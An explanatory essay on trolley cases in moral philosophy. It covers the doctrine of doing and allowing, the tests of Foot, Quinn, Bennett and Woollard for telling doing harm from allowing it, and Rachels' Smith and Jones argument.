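# Doing Harm, Allowing Harm and Self-Sacrifice in Trolley Cases

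## The cases and the questions they raise

Trolley cases are hypothetical stories in which someone can save several people from death only if another person dies. That person is usually a stranger, but in a few cases is the one who has to choose. Moral philosophers have argued over the cases since 1967, because people give opposite verdicts on cases in which the same numbers live and die, and it is hard to say what justifies the difference. The debate bears on the much older questions of when a person may harm someone to help others and how much he must sacrifice for them.

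Trolley cases are named after the runaway trolley, or tram, in the best known of them. In *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays he edited, Lillehammer describes how the cases spread from moral philosophy into medical ethics, the ethics of war, neuroscience and social psychology. He also reports that some philosophers think the whole literature is pointless.

### The five cases

Most of the argument relies on five cases. In each, the agent (the person who acts or declines to act) knows for certain what each choice will lead to, has no other options, and has no reason to think any of the lives at stake is worth more than another.

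In Driver, the brakes of a trolley fail as it heads toward five workmen who cannot get off the track. The driver can stay on course and run down the five, or steer onto a spur and run down the one workman there. Thomson (1985) reported in *The Trolley Problem* that everybody she asked said the driver may turn, and that some said he must.

In Bystander, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by beside the track can reach a switch. The trolley will kill the five unless he throws the switch, which would send it onto the spur, where it would kill one man. Most people say that he may throw it, though some feel more uneasy about him than about a driver who makes the same choice.

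In Fat Man, the agent stands on a footbridge over the track, which has no spur. The only thing heavy enough to stop the trolley is a very large man leaning over the railing. If the agent pushes him, the man dies and the five live; otherwise the five die. Everyone Thomson asked said the agent may not push him.

In Transplant, five patients at a clinic will die today without new organs (two need a lung, two a kidney, one a heart). A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he refuses. The surgeon can either let the five die or cut the young man up and save them. Here too, everybody said that the surgeon may not cut him up.

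Three Options, from 2008, adds a choice to Bystander. The bystander now stands on a second spur, so he can let the five die, turn the trolley onto the lone workman, or turn it onto himself. Thomson thought that the bystander need not turn it onto himself, and few philosophers would disagree. Philosophers do disagree about whether he may turn it onto the workman instead. Thomson thought he may not, while Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, argues that he may.

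Trolley cases rarely resemble real life. Kamm compares them to scientific experiments. A philosopher builds a case in which one theory implies that the agent may act and a rival theory implies that he may not, then counts the intuitive verdict as evidence for the theory it matches. The method depends on these verdicts being reliable, and some psychologists doubt that they deserve so much weight.

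### Where the cases came from

The first trolley case appeared in Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, published the year Parliament legalised abortion in Great Britain. The paper challenges the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. To test the doctrine, Foot compares two cases. In one, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other.

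In both cases, one life is exchanged for five. Foot assumed that we would tell the driver without hesitation to steer toward the one, and that most of us would be appalled by the judge. She acknowledged that a real workman might find a foothold in the tunnel wall and cling on, but asked readers to ignore this possibility. Her essay also contains the basic idea of Transplant, in a passage on killing people to get spare parts for grafting.

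Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the case of the driver in 1976 in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*. She gave the problem its name, put a passenger at the controls in one version, and introduced the heavy man on the footbridge. Her 1985 paper gave the choice to a passer-by at the switch, who has had no part in driving the trolley and kills nobody if he does nothing. In 2008, in *Turning the Trolley*, she changed her mind about him and held that he may not throw the switch, because he may not impose a sacrifice on a stranger that he would not make himself.

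Authors use the phrase "trolley problem" for different puzzles. In 1976 Thomson asked why the driver may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate. In 1985 she asked the same question about the bystander and the surgeon. By 2008 she was asking why the bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the heavy man, and Fischer, in *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry*, uses the name in that sense. Thomson later regretted having "muddied the water", as Lillehammer quotes her, though she did not think it had done much damage. Kamm wants the name to cover every case with the same structure, including one in which someone diverts a flood from a city toward a country town. The critic Barbara Fried applies it more loosely still, to a style of moral philosophy that relies on a few actors and fixed outcomes.

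Which cases we compare determines what we need to explain. Once Thomson denied that the bystander may turn the trolley, there was no difference in permissibility between Bystander and Fat Man left to explain, and she could call the trolley problem a "non-problem". But the contrast between the driver and the surgeon still needed an explanation.

### May, must and must not

An act is forbidden if doing it would be wrong, required if not doing it would be wrong, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Every required act is therefore also permitted, and an act that is permitted but not required is optional. These distinctions matter in Driver, where two people can agree that the driver may turn the trolley but disagree about whether he does wrong by staying on course. In Bystander, many people think that turning the trolley is optional.

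Some optional acts are trivial, like taking one route home instead of another, but others are heroic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) credits the modern discussion of heroic acts to the philosopher J. O. Urmson, who in 1958 attacked the traditional sorting of acts into obligatory, indifferent and prohibited. His example was a soldier who throws himself on an exploding grenade to save the people around him. The act is not obligatory, since nobody could blame him for holding back, and it is plainly not prohibited, but it would be absurd to call it morally indifferent. Urmson concluded that the scheme lacked a class for acts that are good to do but not bad to leave undone. Philosophers call these acts supererogatory, from a Latin verb for paying out more than one owes. Archer's *Heroic Supererogation* gives the civilian example of a passer-by who goes into a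 burning building after hearing cries for help.

In these terms, the bystander in Three Options is permitted to do nothing, and turning the trolley onto himself is supererogatory. Thomson and Kamm disagree about whether turning it onto the workman is permitted or forbidden.

### Negative and positive duties

Foot herself explained her two stories by distinguishing negative duties from positive ones. A negative duty is a duty not to harm or interfere with people, for example by killing or robbing them. A positive duty is a duty to aid them, and Foot used the term broadly to include acts of charity that, strictly speaking, nobody owes. She illustrated the difference with famine. Most of us let people in distant countries starve, and Foot thought there was something wrong with us for doing so, but she thought it nonsense to pretend that this is the same as sending them poisoned food.

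She then asked which duties collide in each story:

- The tram driver has a negative duty not to injure the five and a negative duty not to injure the one. He cannot keep both, so he should do the least injury he can.
- A doctor with a scarce drug can give one patient a massive dose or save five others with a fifth of it each. Only positive duties conflict, and he may save the five.
- The judge has a negative duty not to kill the innocent man and a positive duty to rescue the hostages. Since duties not to injure are in general stricter than duties to help, he may not argue from the driver's case to his own.

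On Foot's view, harming people generally takes more justification than failing to help them, when other things are equal. She did not claim that letting someone die is always the lesser wrong. A man who starves his child to death may be as much a murderer as one who uses poison. She even suspected that someone who deliberately lets a beggar die because researchers need bodies has breached a negative duty.

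This explanation fits Transplant well, because the surgeon would have to kill in order to bring aid. It does not fit Bystander. The passer-by kills one person if he throws the switch and only lets five die if he leaves it alone, so his duties conflict in the same way as the surgeon's. Yet most people think he may throw the switch. Thomson devised the case to raise this problem for Foot.

### Constraints, prerogatives and their opponents

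*Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) formulates maximising act consequentialism as the view that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative open to the agent has more valuable consequences. Utilitarians, the most familiar proponents of this view, measure the value of consequences by welfare. If each life counts equally and nothing else is at stake, the view implies that the agent must save the five in Driver, Bystander, Fat Man and Transplant alike, because five survivors are better than one. The agent must therefore turn the trolley, push the man, and operate.

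Three Options has a different result because seven lives are at stake, including the bystander's own. If he does nothing, two people survive, himself and the workman. If he turns the trolley onto either spur, six survive. Under act consequentialism, doing nothing is therefore forbidden, and he has no reason to prefer one spur to the other. If the switch could turn the trolley only onto his own spur, he would have to kill himself.

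The opponents of act consequentialism, often called deontologists, object that it permits too much and also that it demands too much.

The complaint about permissiveness leads to constraints, which are moral rules against harming someone even when doing so would produce more good overall. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that constraints do not stem from special relationships, so the young man in Transplant is protected simply as a person. Some deontologists think constraints are absolute, as Catholic moral theologians have traditionally held about the intentional killing of the innocent. Others think they may be broken to prevent a catastrophe.

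A consequentialist who counts killings as especially bad outcomes still lacks a constraint against killing, because she would favour one killing that prevented several. Foot imagined a tyrant who will torture five people unless we torture one. If the aim is to minimise torture, we should torture the one. Someone who believes in a constraint says that we must not, even though more torture will follow. This can look paradoxical, and defenders of constraints need to explain it. They also need to say what form the constraint takes, if it protects the man on the footbridge but not the man on the spur. Kamm regards this as the real challenge of the trolley problem.

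The complaint about demandingness leads to prerogatives, which are moral permissions not to produce the most good when doing so would require a great personal sacrifice. The term comes from Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, warns against reading a prerogative as a licence for selfishness, since the agent's concerns may include the well-being of someone else he cares about. Kamm relies on a prerogative when she says that a bystander could decline to turn the trolley if doing so would break his back. Without such permissions there is little room for supererogatory acts, because producing the most good would already be a duty.

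Consequentialists have tried to answer both complaints. Some require the agent to reach only a sufficient level of good, and others assess general rules by their consequences and then judge acts by those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) doubts that the first approach is well motivated or has a non-arbitrary threshold. It also points out that even if agents need not maximise the good, a constraint may still be needed to prohibit them from harming people when they choose to maximise it.

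### Pushing and jumping

Suppose the heavy man on the footbridge also sees the trolley. In one version, the agent pushes him over the railing. In another, the man realizes what is about to happen and jumps to stop the trolley. He dies and the five live in both versions, but people condemn the agent for pushing him and admire the man for jumping.

Jumping and pushing have the same outcome, so the act consequentialist cannot use outcomes to distinguish them. He can say that praising people who jump and blaming people who push does good, but that would justify our reactions without making one act right and the other wrong. Foot's distinction does not obviously help either, since both the man who jumps and the man who pushes bring about a death. Nor does the doctrine of double effect, at least in its plain form, because both men use a body to stop a trolley.

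The cases do differ in who decides about the heavy man's life. *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2013) defines violating someone's autonomy as making a decision for her without her actual or hypothetical consent when she is in a position to make it herself. The man on the bridge is awake and can decide for himself whether to jump. This is a promising start on explaining why he may jump and why nobody may push him. It does not yet explain why people would admire him for jumping, because he has just as much right to stay where he is, and nobody would admire him for that.

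Ordinary verdicts on the footbridge case seem to need both a constraint that forbids the agent to push the heavy man and a prerogative that frees the heavy man from a duty to jump. If both hold, everyone on the bridge is permitted to do nothing while five people die.

The first question in a case of this kind is whether the agent causes a death or fails to prevent one. The second is whether that difference matters morally. If it does, killing needs a special justification, and the next question is whether saving five people provides one, and why it might do so at the switch but not on the footbridge. Where killing a stranger still seems permissible, we can ask whether the agent must bear the harm himself or may impose it on someone else. If he does bear it himself, we need to explain why he may do to himself what he may not do to another, and why people praise him for it.

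## How to tell doing harm from allowing it

A man does harm if he holds a swimmer's head under water, and allows harm if he could throw a drowning swimmer a life preserver but does not. Nobody disputes cases like these, but philosophers have not agreed on a rule that sorts them. Every proposed test gets the easy cases right but faces invented counterexamples. The philosopher Shelly Kagan used a series of these to try to discredit the distinction, and Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, calls them "gimmicky cases". Trolley cases are gimmicky too, so deciding whether the driver, the bystander or the man on the bridge kills anybody requires a test that works in contrived cases. Whether killing is harder to justify than letting die is a separate question.

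### What the distinction is not

Doing harm tends to go with intending it, but people can also do harm unintentionally or allow it intentionally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out, a motorist who runs someone over without noticing has killed her, while a man may deliberately let a child drown to inherit the child's fortune.

Effort doesn't reliably separate doing harm from allowing it either. Refraining from killing usually takes less effort than saving a life, but throwing a life preserver is easy, and a driver whose brakes have failed might have to cling to a tree to keep his light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian and killing him. How certain the harm is doesn't matter either. A poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of failing still kills if they work. If the only person who can water a plant doesn't, its death is guaranteed, but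 that person only allows it.

Foot argued that the difference between doing harm and allowing it is not the difference between moving and keeping still. Her example is an actor who spoils a performance, rather than allowing it to be spoiled, by failing to turn up. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) borrows an example of the opposite kind. A man who will be disfigured unless he has an expensive operation snatches a rich man's wallet, and the rich man chases him and takes it back. The rich man merely allows the disfigurement, even though he moves. Not everyone accepts examples of this kind, because two of the main tests rely on something close to the contrast between action and inaction.

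We also can't define doing harm as whichever is morally worse. Killing in self-defence can be justified but is still killing, and parents who leave their children unfed let them die, even though their behaviour is appalling. Such a definition would also make it trivially true that doing harm is worse. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments from 2008 in which Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral judgement of behaviour influenced whether they called it doing or allowing. Philosophers treat their own sense of each case as data, so this finding is a reason for caution about everything below.

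We cannot tell doing harm from allowing it by asking whether someone caused the harm, because on a common account of causation people also cause harm they allow. On this account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If houseplants die because their owner did not water them, the owner's failure to water them caused their deaths. Perhaps "cause" has a narrower sense that fits only doing harm, but we would need to know what that sense is before we could use it as a test.

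### Taking the agent out of the story

The simplest tests are based on what would have happened without the agent. Kagan considers a test on which an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. By this test, someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, because the swimmer would otherwise have lived, whereas an onlooker who fails to rescue a drowning swimmer allows harm, because the swimmer would have drowned anyway.

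In Kagan's own counterexample, a king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses, and the younger brother starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. By this test the king killed his brother, but he plainly only let him starve.

Suppose we test whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been away from the scene, rather than if the agent had never existed. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objects with the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. The prisoner would have died even if Franz had been absent, so this test absurdly implies that Franz merely allowed the death.

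Alan Donagan's version leaves the agent where he is but imagines that he has lost the power to act, as if he were asleep. As Bennett restates it in *Negation and Abstention*, a person allows something to happen if he could have prevented it and it would also have happened had he not exercised his agency at all. This test gives the right answer about the king, who would have fed nobody if he had been asleep, but the wrong one about Franz, since Hans would have taken over. It also has trouble with involuntary movements that the agent could have suppressed. In one case, a vehicle without brakes stands on a slope above a cliff, and a man beside it feels a muscular spasm coming on that will make his body shove it. He could suppress the spasm but chooses not to, and the vehicle goes over the edge. On Donagan's test, he only allowed it to roll, and Bennett suspects that few people would be comfortable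 saying so.

Every case of allowing harm becomes a case of doing harm if we try to be more precise and ask whether the harm would have happened without the agent's particular response. If I watch Maude drown, for example, she would have survived had I not refused to save her.

Woollard thinks these tests all wrongly assume that whenever an agent does or allows harm, his behaviour must make the difference to whether the harm occurs. She calls this the difference assumption. Franz's case shows that it is false, because someone who kills is still a killer even if another person would otherwise have done it. She would keep the counterfactual question but ask it about the agent's behaviour instead of the harm. If Franz had not existed, it would not be true that Franz tortured anyone, so torturing was something he did. But if an onlooker had not existed, it would still be true that he did not help.

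### Foot's sequences

Foot's test does not depend on what would otherwise have happened. We think of a death as the outcome of a particular sequence of events, and a coroner who says what someone died of is picking that sequence out. Foot distinguished four ways in which an agent can be related to it:

- He initiates it, as when he pushes a boulder that rolls down and crushes someone.
- He sustains it, by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
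- He enables it, by removing an obstacle that was holding it back, as when someone pulls a plug and lets the water flow.
- He forbears to prevent it, as when he could stop a leaking tap but lets it drip.

On Foot's test, an agent does harm by starting or sustaining the sequence of events that leads to it, and allows harm by enabling that sequence or refraining from preventing it. The test classifies both of the awkward cases correctly. Franz did harm because he started the sequence that killed his victim, whatever Hans had in mind. The king allowed harm because he did nothing to start his brother's hunger.

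Warren Quinn objected with a case in which a man always refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, the furnace goes out, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has let him die. But the neighbour was warm and safe when the man left, so it is hard to say that a fatal sequence was already under way. The philosopher Samuel Rickless replies that it was, because the weather was getting worse and the neighbour was vulnerable to cold. Woollard gives what seems a better answer, that what matters is whether the sequence is suitably independent of the agent, not when it starts. A rescuer who drives past a trapped man allows his death whether the boulder is already rolling or will only start hours later.

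Foot never explained what makes something independent of the agent in this sense. It cannot be that the agent makes no causal difference, because someone who lets a harm happen could usually have stopped it. Her test therefore works best when we already have a firm idea of who started the events in question.

### Quinn's positive and negative agency

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) returned to the contrast between action and inaction and applied it to the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. The agent does harm if that contribution is an action (positive agency), and allows harm if it is a failure to act (negative agency). One contribution is more direct than a second if the second helps to explain the harm only by explaining the first.

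Woollard illustrates the test with a mountain rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when he sees a third, Charlie, trapped in the path of a boulder. If he drives on, the two live and Charlie dies. Driving is an action, but it helps explain Charlie's death only because it explains why the rescuer did not stop to free him. His most direct contribution to the death is therefore a failure to act. If the boulder were blocking the road and he pushed it onto Charlie to get past, his most direct contribution would be the push.

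Quinn made one large exception. In his example, you are on a train, on your way to save some people from drowning, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run on because you want to reach the people in the water. Quinn thought that you kill the person on the track, although you have not moved, because the train's movement counts as your action. If you had failed to stop it for some other reason, and would not have minded somebody else stopping it, you would only have let the person die. Intention can therefore determine whether you kill in these cases, although the standard examples seemed to rule it out.

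Bennett raised the more basic complaint that Quinn does not say what makes something an action. We all know that pushing a boulder is an action and that not helping is a failure to act, but why shouldn't we describe the push as a failure to leave the boulder where it was?

### Bennett's count of possible movements

Bennett tried to distinguish doing harm from allowing it without relying on the word "not". In his test, E is all the facts about the agent's surroundings at the relevant moment, and A is the least informative fact about how the agent moved that, together with E, guarantees the harm. The agent does harm if A is a positive fact and allows it if A is negative.

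The test for whether A is positive or negative uses a square in which each point represents one way the agent could have moved, including keeping still. If A is true at nearly all the points, it gives very little information about what he did, and it is negative. If A is true only in a small part of the square, it is positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the test as saying that the agent allowed the harm if most of the ways he could have behaved would have led to it, and did the harm otherwise.

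Bennett applies this to a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In Push, the agent shoves a stationary vehicle. Very few of the movements he could have made would have sent it over the edge, so he makes it fall. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling, and the agent makes a daisy chain when he could have put a rock in its way. Almost anything he might have done would have left the vehicle rolling, so he allows it to fall.

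Infinitely many movements would save the vehicle and infinitely many would not, so counting cannot show which group is larger. Bennett instead compares the movements by how specific they are. Each movement that puts the rock in place has an equally specific near miss, such as a kick that passes just beside the rock. The near misses therefore take up as much of the square as the rescues do. Since they are only a tiny part of the region in which the vehicle is lost, that region must be far larger than the region of rescues. Bennett admits that he may have chosen the wrong measure, and his test yields no result if neither region is much larger than the other.

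Keeping still causes trouble for it. Quinn described two cases involving a man called Henry:

- In Immobility 1, dust will settle and close an electric circuit if Henry stays completely still, and the explosion will kill Bill. Any movement would prevent this.
- In Immobility 2, any movement by Henry will trip a motion detector and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Bill is safe only if Henry stays still.

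On Bennett's test, Henry does harm if he keeps still in Immobility 1 and merely allows it if he waves an arm in Immobility 2. Most people think it is the other way round.

Bennett accepted the verdict on the dust and tried to explain the intuition away. In ordinary life, keeping still is nearly always one of many ways to let something happen, so we assume that it always is. He asks us to imagine Henry straining to keep still because he wants the explosion. It then seems more natural to say that Henry makes it happen. In another of Bennett's examples, a person finds himself sitting on someone's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. If he stays there until she dies, it is hard to believe that he merely let her die. These examples show that keeping still can be a way of doing harm, but they help much less with the other half of the problem, since Henry seems to kill Bill when he waves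 his arm at the motion detector.

Bennett concluded that his test and Donagan's "somehow share the truth between them", and that we confidently say someone allowed something only when both tests agree.

Howard-Snyder's case of the assassin Sassan is a problem for both of them. Sassan is about to shoot Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, watches, ready to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could turn his gun on Baxter, but he shoots Victor. Nearly everything else he might have done would also have left Victor dead, so on Bennett's test he merely allows Victor's death, even though he shot him. Bennett replied that Sassan at least made Victor die at that moment, since Baxter would have fired a little later. But Howard-Snyder can change the case so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same time.

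According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard suggests repairing Bennett's test by asking whether most of the agent's possible movements would have left the relevant fact about his behaviour true. Most of Sassan's possible movements would not have included pulling the trigger, so he did harm. But to apply the repaired test, we must first know which fact is relevant, and Bennett's test was supposed to tell us that.

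### Removing a barrier

The tests disagree most openly about people who take away something that was keeping a victim safe. Four examples bring out the difficulty:

- In Burning Building, someone leaps from a burning building toward a self-standing net that a firefighter has put there. In one version, his enemy whisks the net away. In another, the firefighter moves it to catch a larger number of people.
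- In Hospital, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it. She unplugs the first patient to save the five.
- In Gallows, an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and the agent pulls the lever.
- In Impoverished Village, your accountant has misunderstood you and is on the point of giving a tenth of your income to a distant village, where people will die without the money. You phone to stop him.

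The enemy and the hangman seem to do harm, while the doctor and the person on the phone seem only to allow it. Yet all four act, and each removes something that was preventing a victim's death. On Quinn's test and Bennett's, all four do harm. Quinn said that special amendments might be needed for withdrawing aid, but he never supplied them. Readers usually take Foot to hold that all four merely enable harm, and so allow it.

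Rickless argues that removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm. He says that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment of what he does with the net, and that Gallows is different because nothing threatened the man until the agent pulled the lever, so the agent started the fatal sequence. His point about Gallows is convincing, but his point about malice is less so, because Woollard can produce the same contrast without any malice. Suppose a man takes the net from under the jumper to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. His motive is the same whoever owns the net, yet he seems to kill the jumper if it is the jumper's, whereas if it is his own he refuses to let someone else use it.

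In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan looks for the criteria we ordinarily use to judge whether removing a protection does harm or allows it. On his rule, removing a protection counts as allowing harm if the agent provided it and it either needs more from the agent to keep working or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, it counts as doing harm.

On McMahan's view, the enemy does harm because he did not provide the net. The firefighter allows harm because he provided the net and it has not yet caught anybody. If a colleague moves the net for the firefighter, McMahan can treat the two as a team. The doctor allows her patient's death because she provided the respirator and he depends on continuing aid from it. You also allow harm in the village case, because your money has not yet arrived. Gallows is awkward for McMahan, however, if the hangman owns the trapdoor. The hangman's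 own property then keeps the man standing, so the rule may imply that the hangman merely lets him die.

Woollard thinks who owns the barrier matters more than whether it is already working. Suppose the villagers have been living for a year on the interest from your bank account, which reaches them automatically. That aid sustains itself and is already working, but if you withdraw the money, you only allow harm. You may still owe them some notice. If the money were theirs, taking it would be doing harm.

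Other philosophers put barrier removal into a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and thinks it is morally like allowing harm unless what the victim needs belongs to someone other than the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources, and thinks its moral status depends largely on who has a right to them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling. On their definition, an agent enables harm when something he did is relevant to the harm but no complete causal process connects the two. They think an agent must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. Barry, Øverland and Matthew Lindauer also ran experiments which, they argue, show that people treat enabling as a separate category.

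With a third category, we don't have to misclassify the firefighter and the enemy, but the category does not explain why they seem so different from each other. It must also account for guns. Jonathan Schaffer observed that pulling the trigger of many guns releases a catch, called the sear, that holds back a spring. The shooter therefore removes a barrier, but nobody would conclude that people who shoot their victims merely enable them to die.

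### Woollard's substantial facts

Woollard tries to complete Foot's test. On her version, an agent does harm if and only if some fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. He merely allows harm if his behaviour is relevant only as a background condition. To tell these apart, she distinguishes substantial facts, which can be part of a sequence, from non-substantial ones, which normally cannot. The main way for a fact to be substantial is to be positive. For example, the fact that a boulder is rolling is substantial, but the fact that there is no wall in front of it is not.

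She tests this on Bob, who has a poisonous snakebite and is hurrying to hospital, and Victor, who is trapped below a boulder. If Bob pushes the boulder out of the road and it rolls onto Victor, every link from the push to the death is a positive fact, so Bob does harm. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob does not drive his car into its path, his only contribution is a negative fact, and he allows harm.

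Now suppose that Bob's car is already parked in the boulder's path and he drives it away. Driving away is a positive fact, but it matters to Victor only because the car is no longer there. It would not have mattered if the boulder had been too big for the car to stop. Woollard therefore concludes that Bob merely allows Victor's death. But if the car belongs to Victor, Bob does harm. Woollard treats the absence of a barrier as "relatively substantial", and as part of the sequence leading to harm, when the barrier belongs to the victim but not when it belongs to the agent. "Belongs" here need not mean legal ownership, and a borrowed car would count.

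Woollard accepts that who killed whom can depend on who owns a car, odd as that may seem, because she thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm is about whether one person intrudes on what belongs to another. To handle guns, she adds that the sear, besides being a barrier, creates the pressure that fires the bullet, so a person who releases it makes his own property do harm.

Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, challenges her account with the example of a stabbing. Smith stabs Jones in the heart, blood stops flowing to Jones's brain, and he dies. The stabbing kills Jones only through the absence of blood flow, which is a negative fact, so Smith seems merely to have allowed him to die. Woollard also counts negative facts as substantial if they are contrary to what we normally presuppose, and one might reply that the absence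 of blood flow is substantial because we normally presuppose that blood flows. Blair answers that a stabbing is still a killing in a place where stabbings are common. He makes the same point about a bomb that sucks the oxygen out of the air in a long war where such bombs no longer surprise anyone.

Woollard's rule about belongings seems to handle both cases better. Jones's blood is his own, so its failure to reach his brain is relatively substantial no matter how often people are stabbed. She also counts unclaimed natural resources as the victim's when he is obviously using them, which covers the air he breathes.

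### The tests applied to trolley cases

The table applies four of the tests to three trolley choices and two ways of dying for someone else. The Driver row covers what the driver does after the brakes fail. In the last row, a man who cannot swim is in deep water, holding his own life preserver, and gives it to someone else.

| What happens | Foot | Quinn | Bennett | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
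| Driver sits still and the five die | Does harm: he set the trolley going | Allows harm: he fails to steer | Allows harm: most movements would leave the trolley on course | Allows harm by sitting still, but his earlier driving is part of the sequence |
| Bystander turns the trolley and the workman dies | Does harm: he starts the sequence that reaches the workman | Does harm: he throws the switch | Does harm: few movements would throw the switch | Does harm: positive facts lead all the way to the death |
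| Bystander refrains and the five die | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| A man jumps in front of the trolley and dies | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| A man gives away the life preserver he needs and drowns | Allows harm: he removes what was holding back his drowning | Does harm: he hands it over | Does harm: few movements would give it away | Unclear: the preserver belongs to both agent and victim, who are the same man |

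All four tests agree that the bystander in Bystander does harm if he turns the trolley and allows harm if he refrains, so Foot could not have escaped Thomson's objection by adopting one of the other tests. They also count jumping in front of the trolley as doing harm to oneself.

Foot's, Quinn's and Woollard's tests can give different answers about the driver. Foot's solution requires that he kill the five if he stays on course, because only then does he face a choice between killing five and killing one. Her test gives that result because it takes account of who started the trolley. If we consider only his sitting still, he seems to be in the same position as the bystander. Quinn's and Woollard's tests can give Foot's answer if we also count his earlier driving, but he was doing nothing wrong then, and it is not obvious how much having already started a danger changes what someone may do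 now. Quinn's rule about trains may also give Foot's answer. If the driver stays on course because he wants the trolley to run straight on and miss the workman, perhaps its motion counts as his action and he kills the five. But then a bystander who refrains from turning the trolley for the same reason also kills them, which few people would accept.

The tests give different results when a man gives away his life preserver, because doing so is both an action and the removal of a barrier. Woollard's rules were written for cases with two people. They count the absence of a barrier as part of the sequence leading to the harm if the barrier belongs to the victim, but not if it belongs to the agent. Here the agent and the victim are the same man, so the barrier belongs to both. Taken literally, her rule about the victim would even imply that a man does harm to himself by failing to reach for a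 preserver, since the hand he does not stretch out is the victim's. It seems more sensible to treat the preserver he gives away as the agent's, because nobody is intruding on him. On that reading, Woollard's test, like Foot's, implies that he allows his own death.

The man would more clearly be sacrificing himself by allowing harm if the life preserver were drifting past and he left it for someone behind him. Foot's, Quinn's and Bennett's tests all imply that he would be letting himself die, because he would be refraining from preventing his own drowning, his most direct contribution to his death would be a failure to act, and most of the ways he could have moved would not have got him the preserver.

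## Whether the difference between doing and allowing matters morally

Most people think the mountain rescuer may leave Charlie in the path of the rolling boulder to get his two injured passengers to hospital. But if the boulder is blocking the road, most people think he may not push it onto Charlie to get through, although the same three lives are at stake. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, pushing the boulder needs a stronger justification because it does harm, while driving on merely allows it.

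Rejecting the doctrine would change much more than our view of this case. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard quotes Foot's remark that we do not consider keeping back money from Oxfam to buy a winter coat morally equivalent to murdering someone to pay for the coat. If they were equivalent, Woollard argues, either we would be allowed to kill for the sake of our personal projects or we would have to make constant sacrifices to save strangers. In *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, Woollard adds that anyone who rejects consequentialism needs this doctrine or a replacement for it.

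### Smith and Jones

The best-known attack on the doctrine comes from medical ethics. In 1973 the American Medical Association endorsed the view that a doctor may sometimes stop treating a dying patient but may never intentionally kill one. Rachels (1975) argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that this policy relied on the belief that killing is in itself worse than letting die. He tested the belief with two cases meant to be alike except that one involves killing and the other involves letting die.

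Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He sneaks into the bathroom while the child is in the bath, drowns him, and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he comes in, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

Rachels thinks that neither man behaved better than the other, and that it would be no defense for Jones to plead that he had only let the child die. Rachels infers that the bare difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself, so a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons. He says people believe otherwise because the killings they hear about are mostly murders, while the cases of letting die mostly involve compassionate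 doctors. *Killing and letting die*, an encyclopedia article from 2001, calls the view that the two are equally bad the Equivalence Thesis.

If this thesis is true, the rescuer cannot defend driving past Charlie and condemn the push merely because the first lets him die and the second kills him. Saving two people when one dies would justify both acts, unless they differ in some other morally relevant way.

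### Whether the pair is fair

The philosopher Scott Hill denies that the Smith and Jones cases differ in only one respect. Jones can either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith cannot let his cousin die because nothing threatens the child until Smith arrives. In 2018 Hill added a case in which Jones finds the child drowning but insists on killing him instead of letting him drown. Hill thinks this is worse than what either man did originally, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

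But Smith also killed his cousin, so the wrongness of killing cannot by itself explain why the new Jones is worse than Smith. The new Jones differs in that he prefers killing to letting die. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, answers that this preference needs explaining too. A murderer who insists on wearing a green T-shirt rather than a red one does not make his crime any worse, because the colour doesn't matter. If the difference between killing and letting die didn't matter either, insisting on killing shouldn't make the crime any worse. Critics who say the preference makes the new Jones worse therefore have to explain why preferring to kill is worse than preferring to let die.

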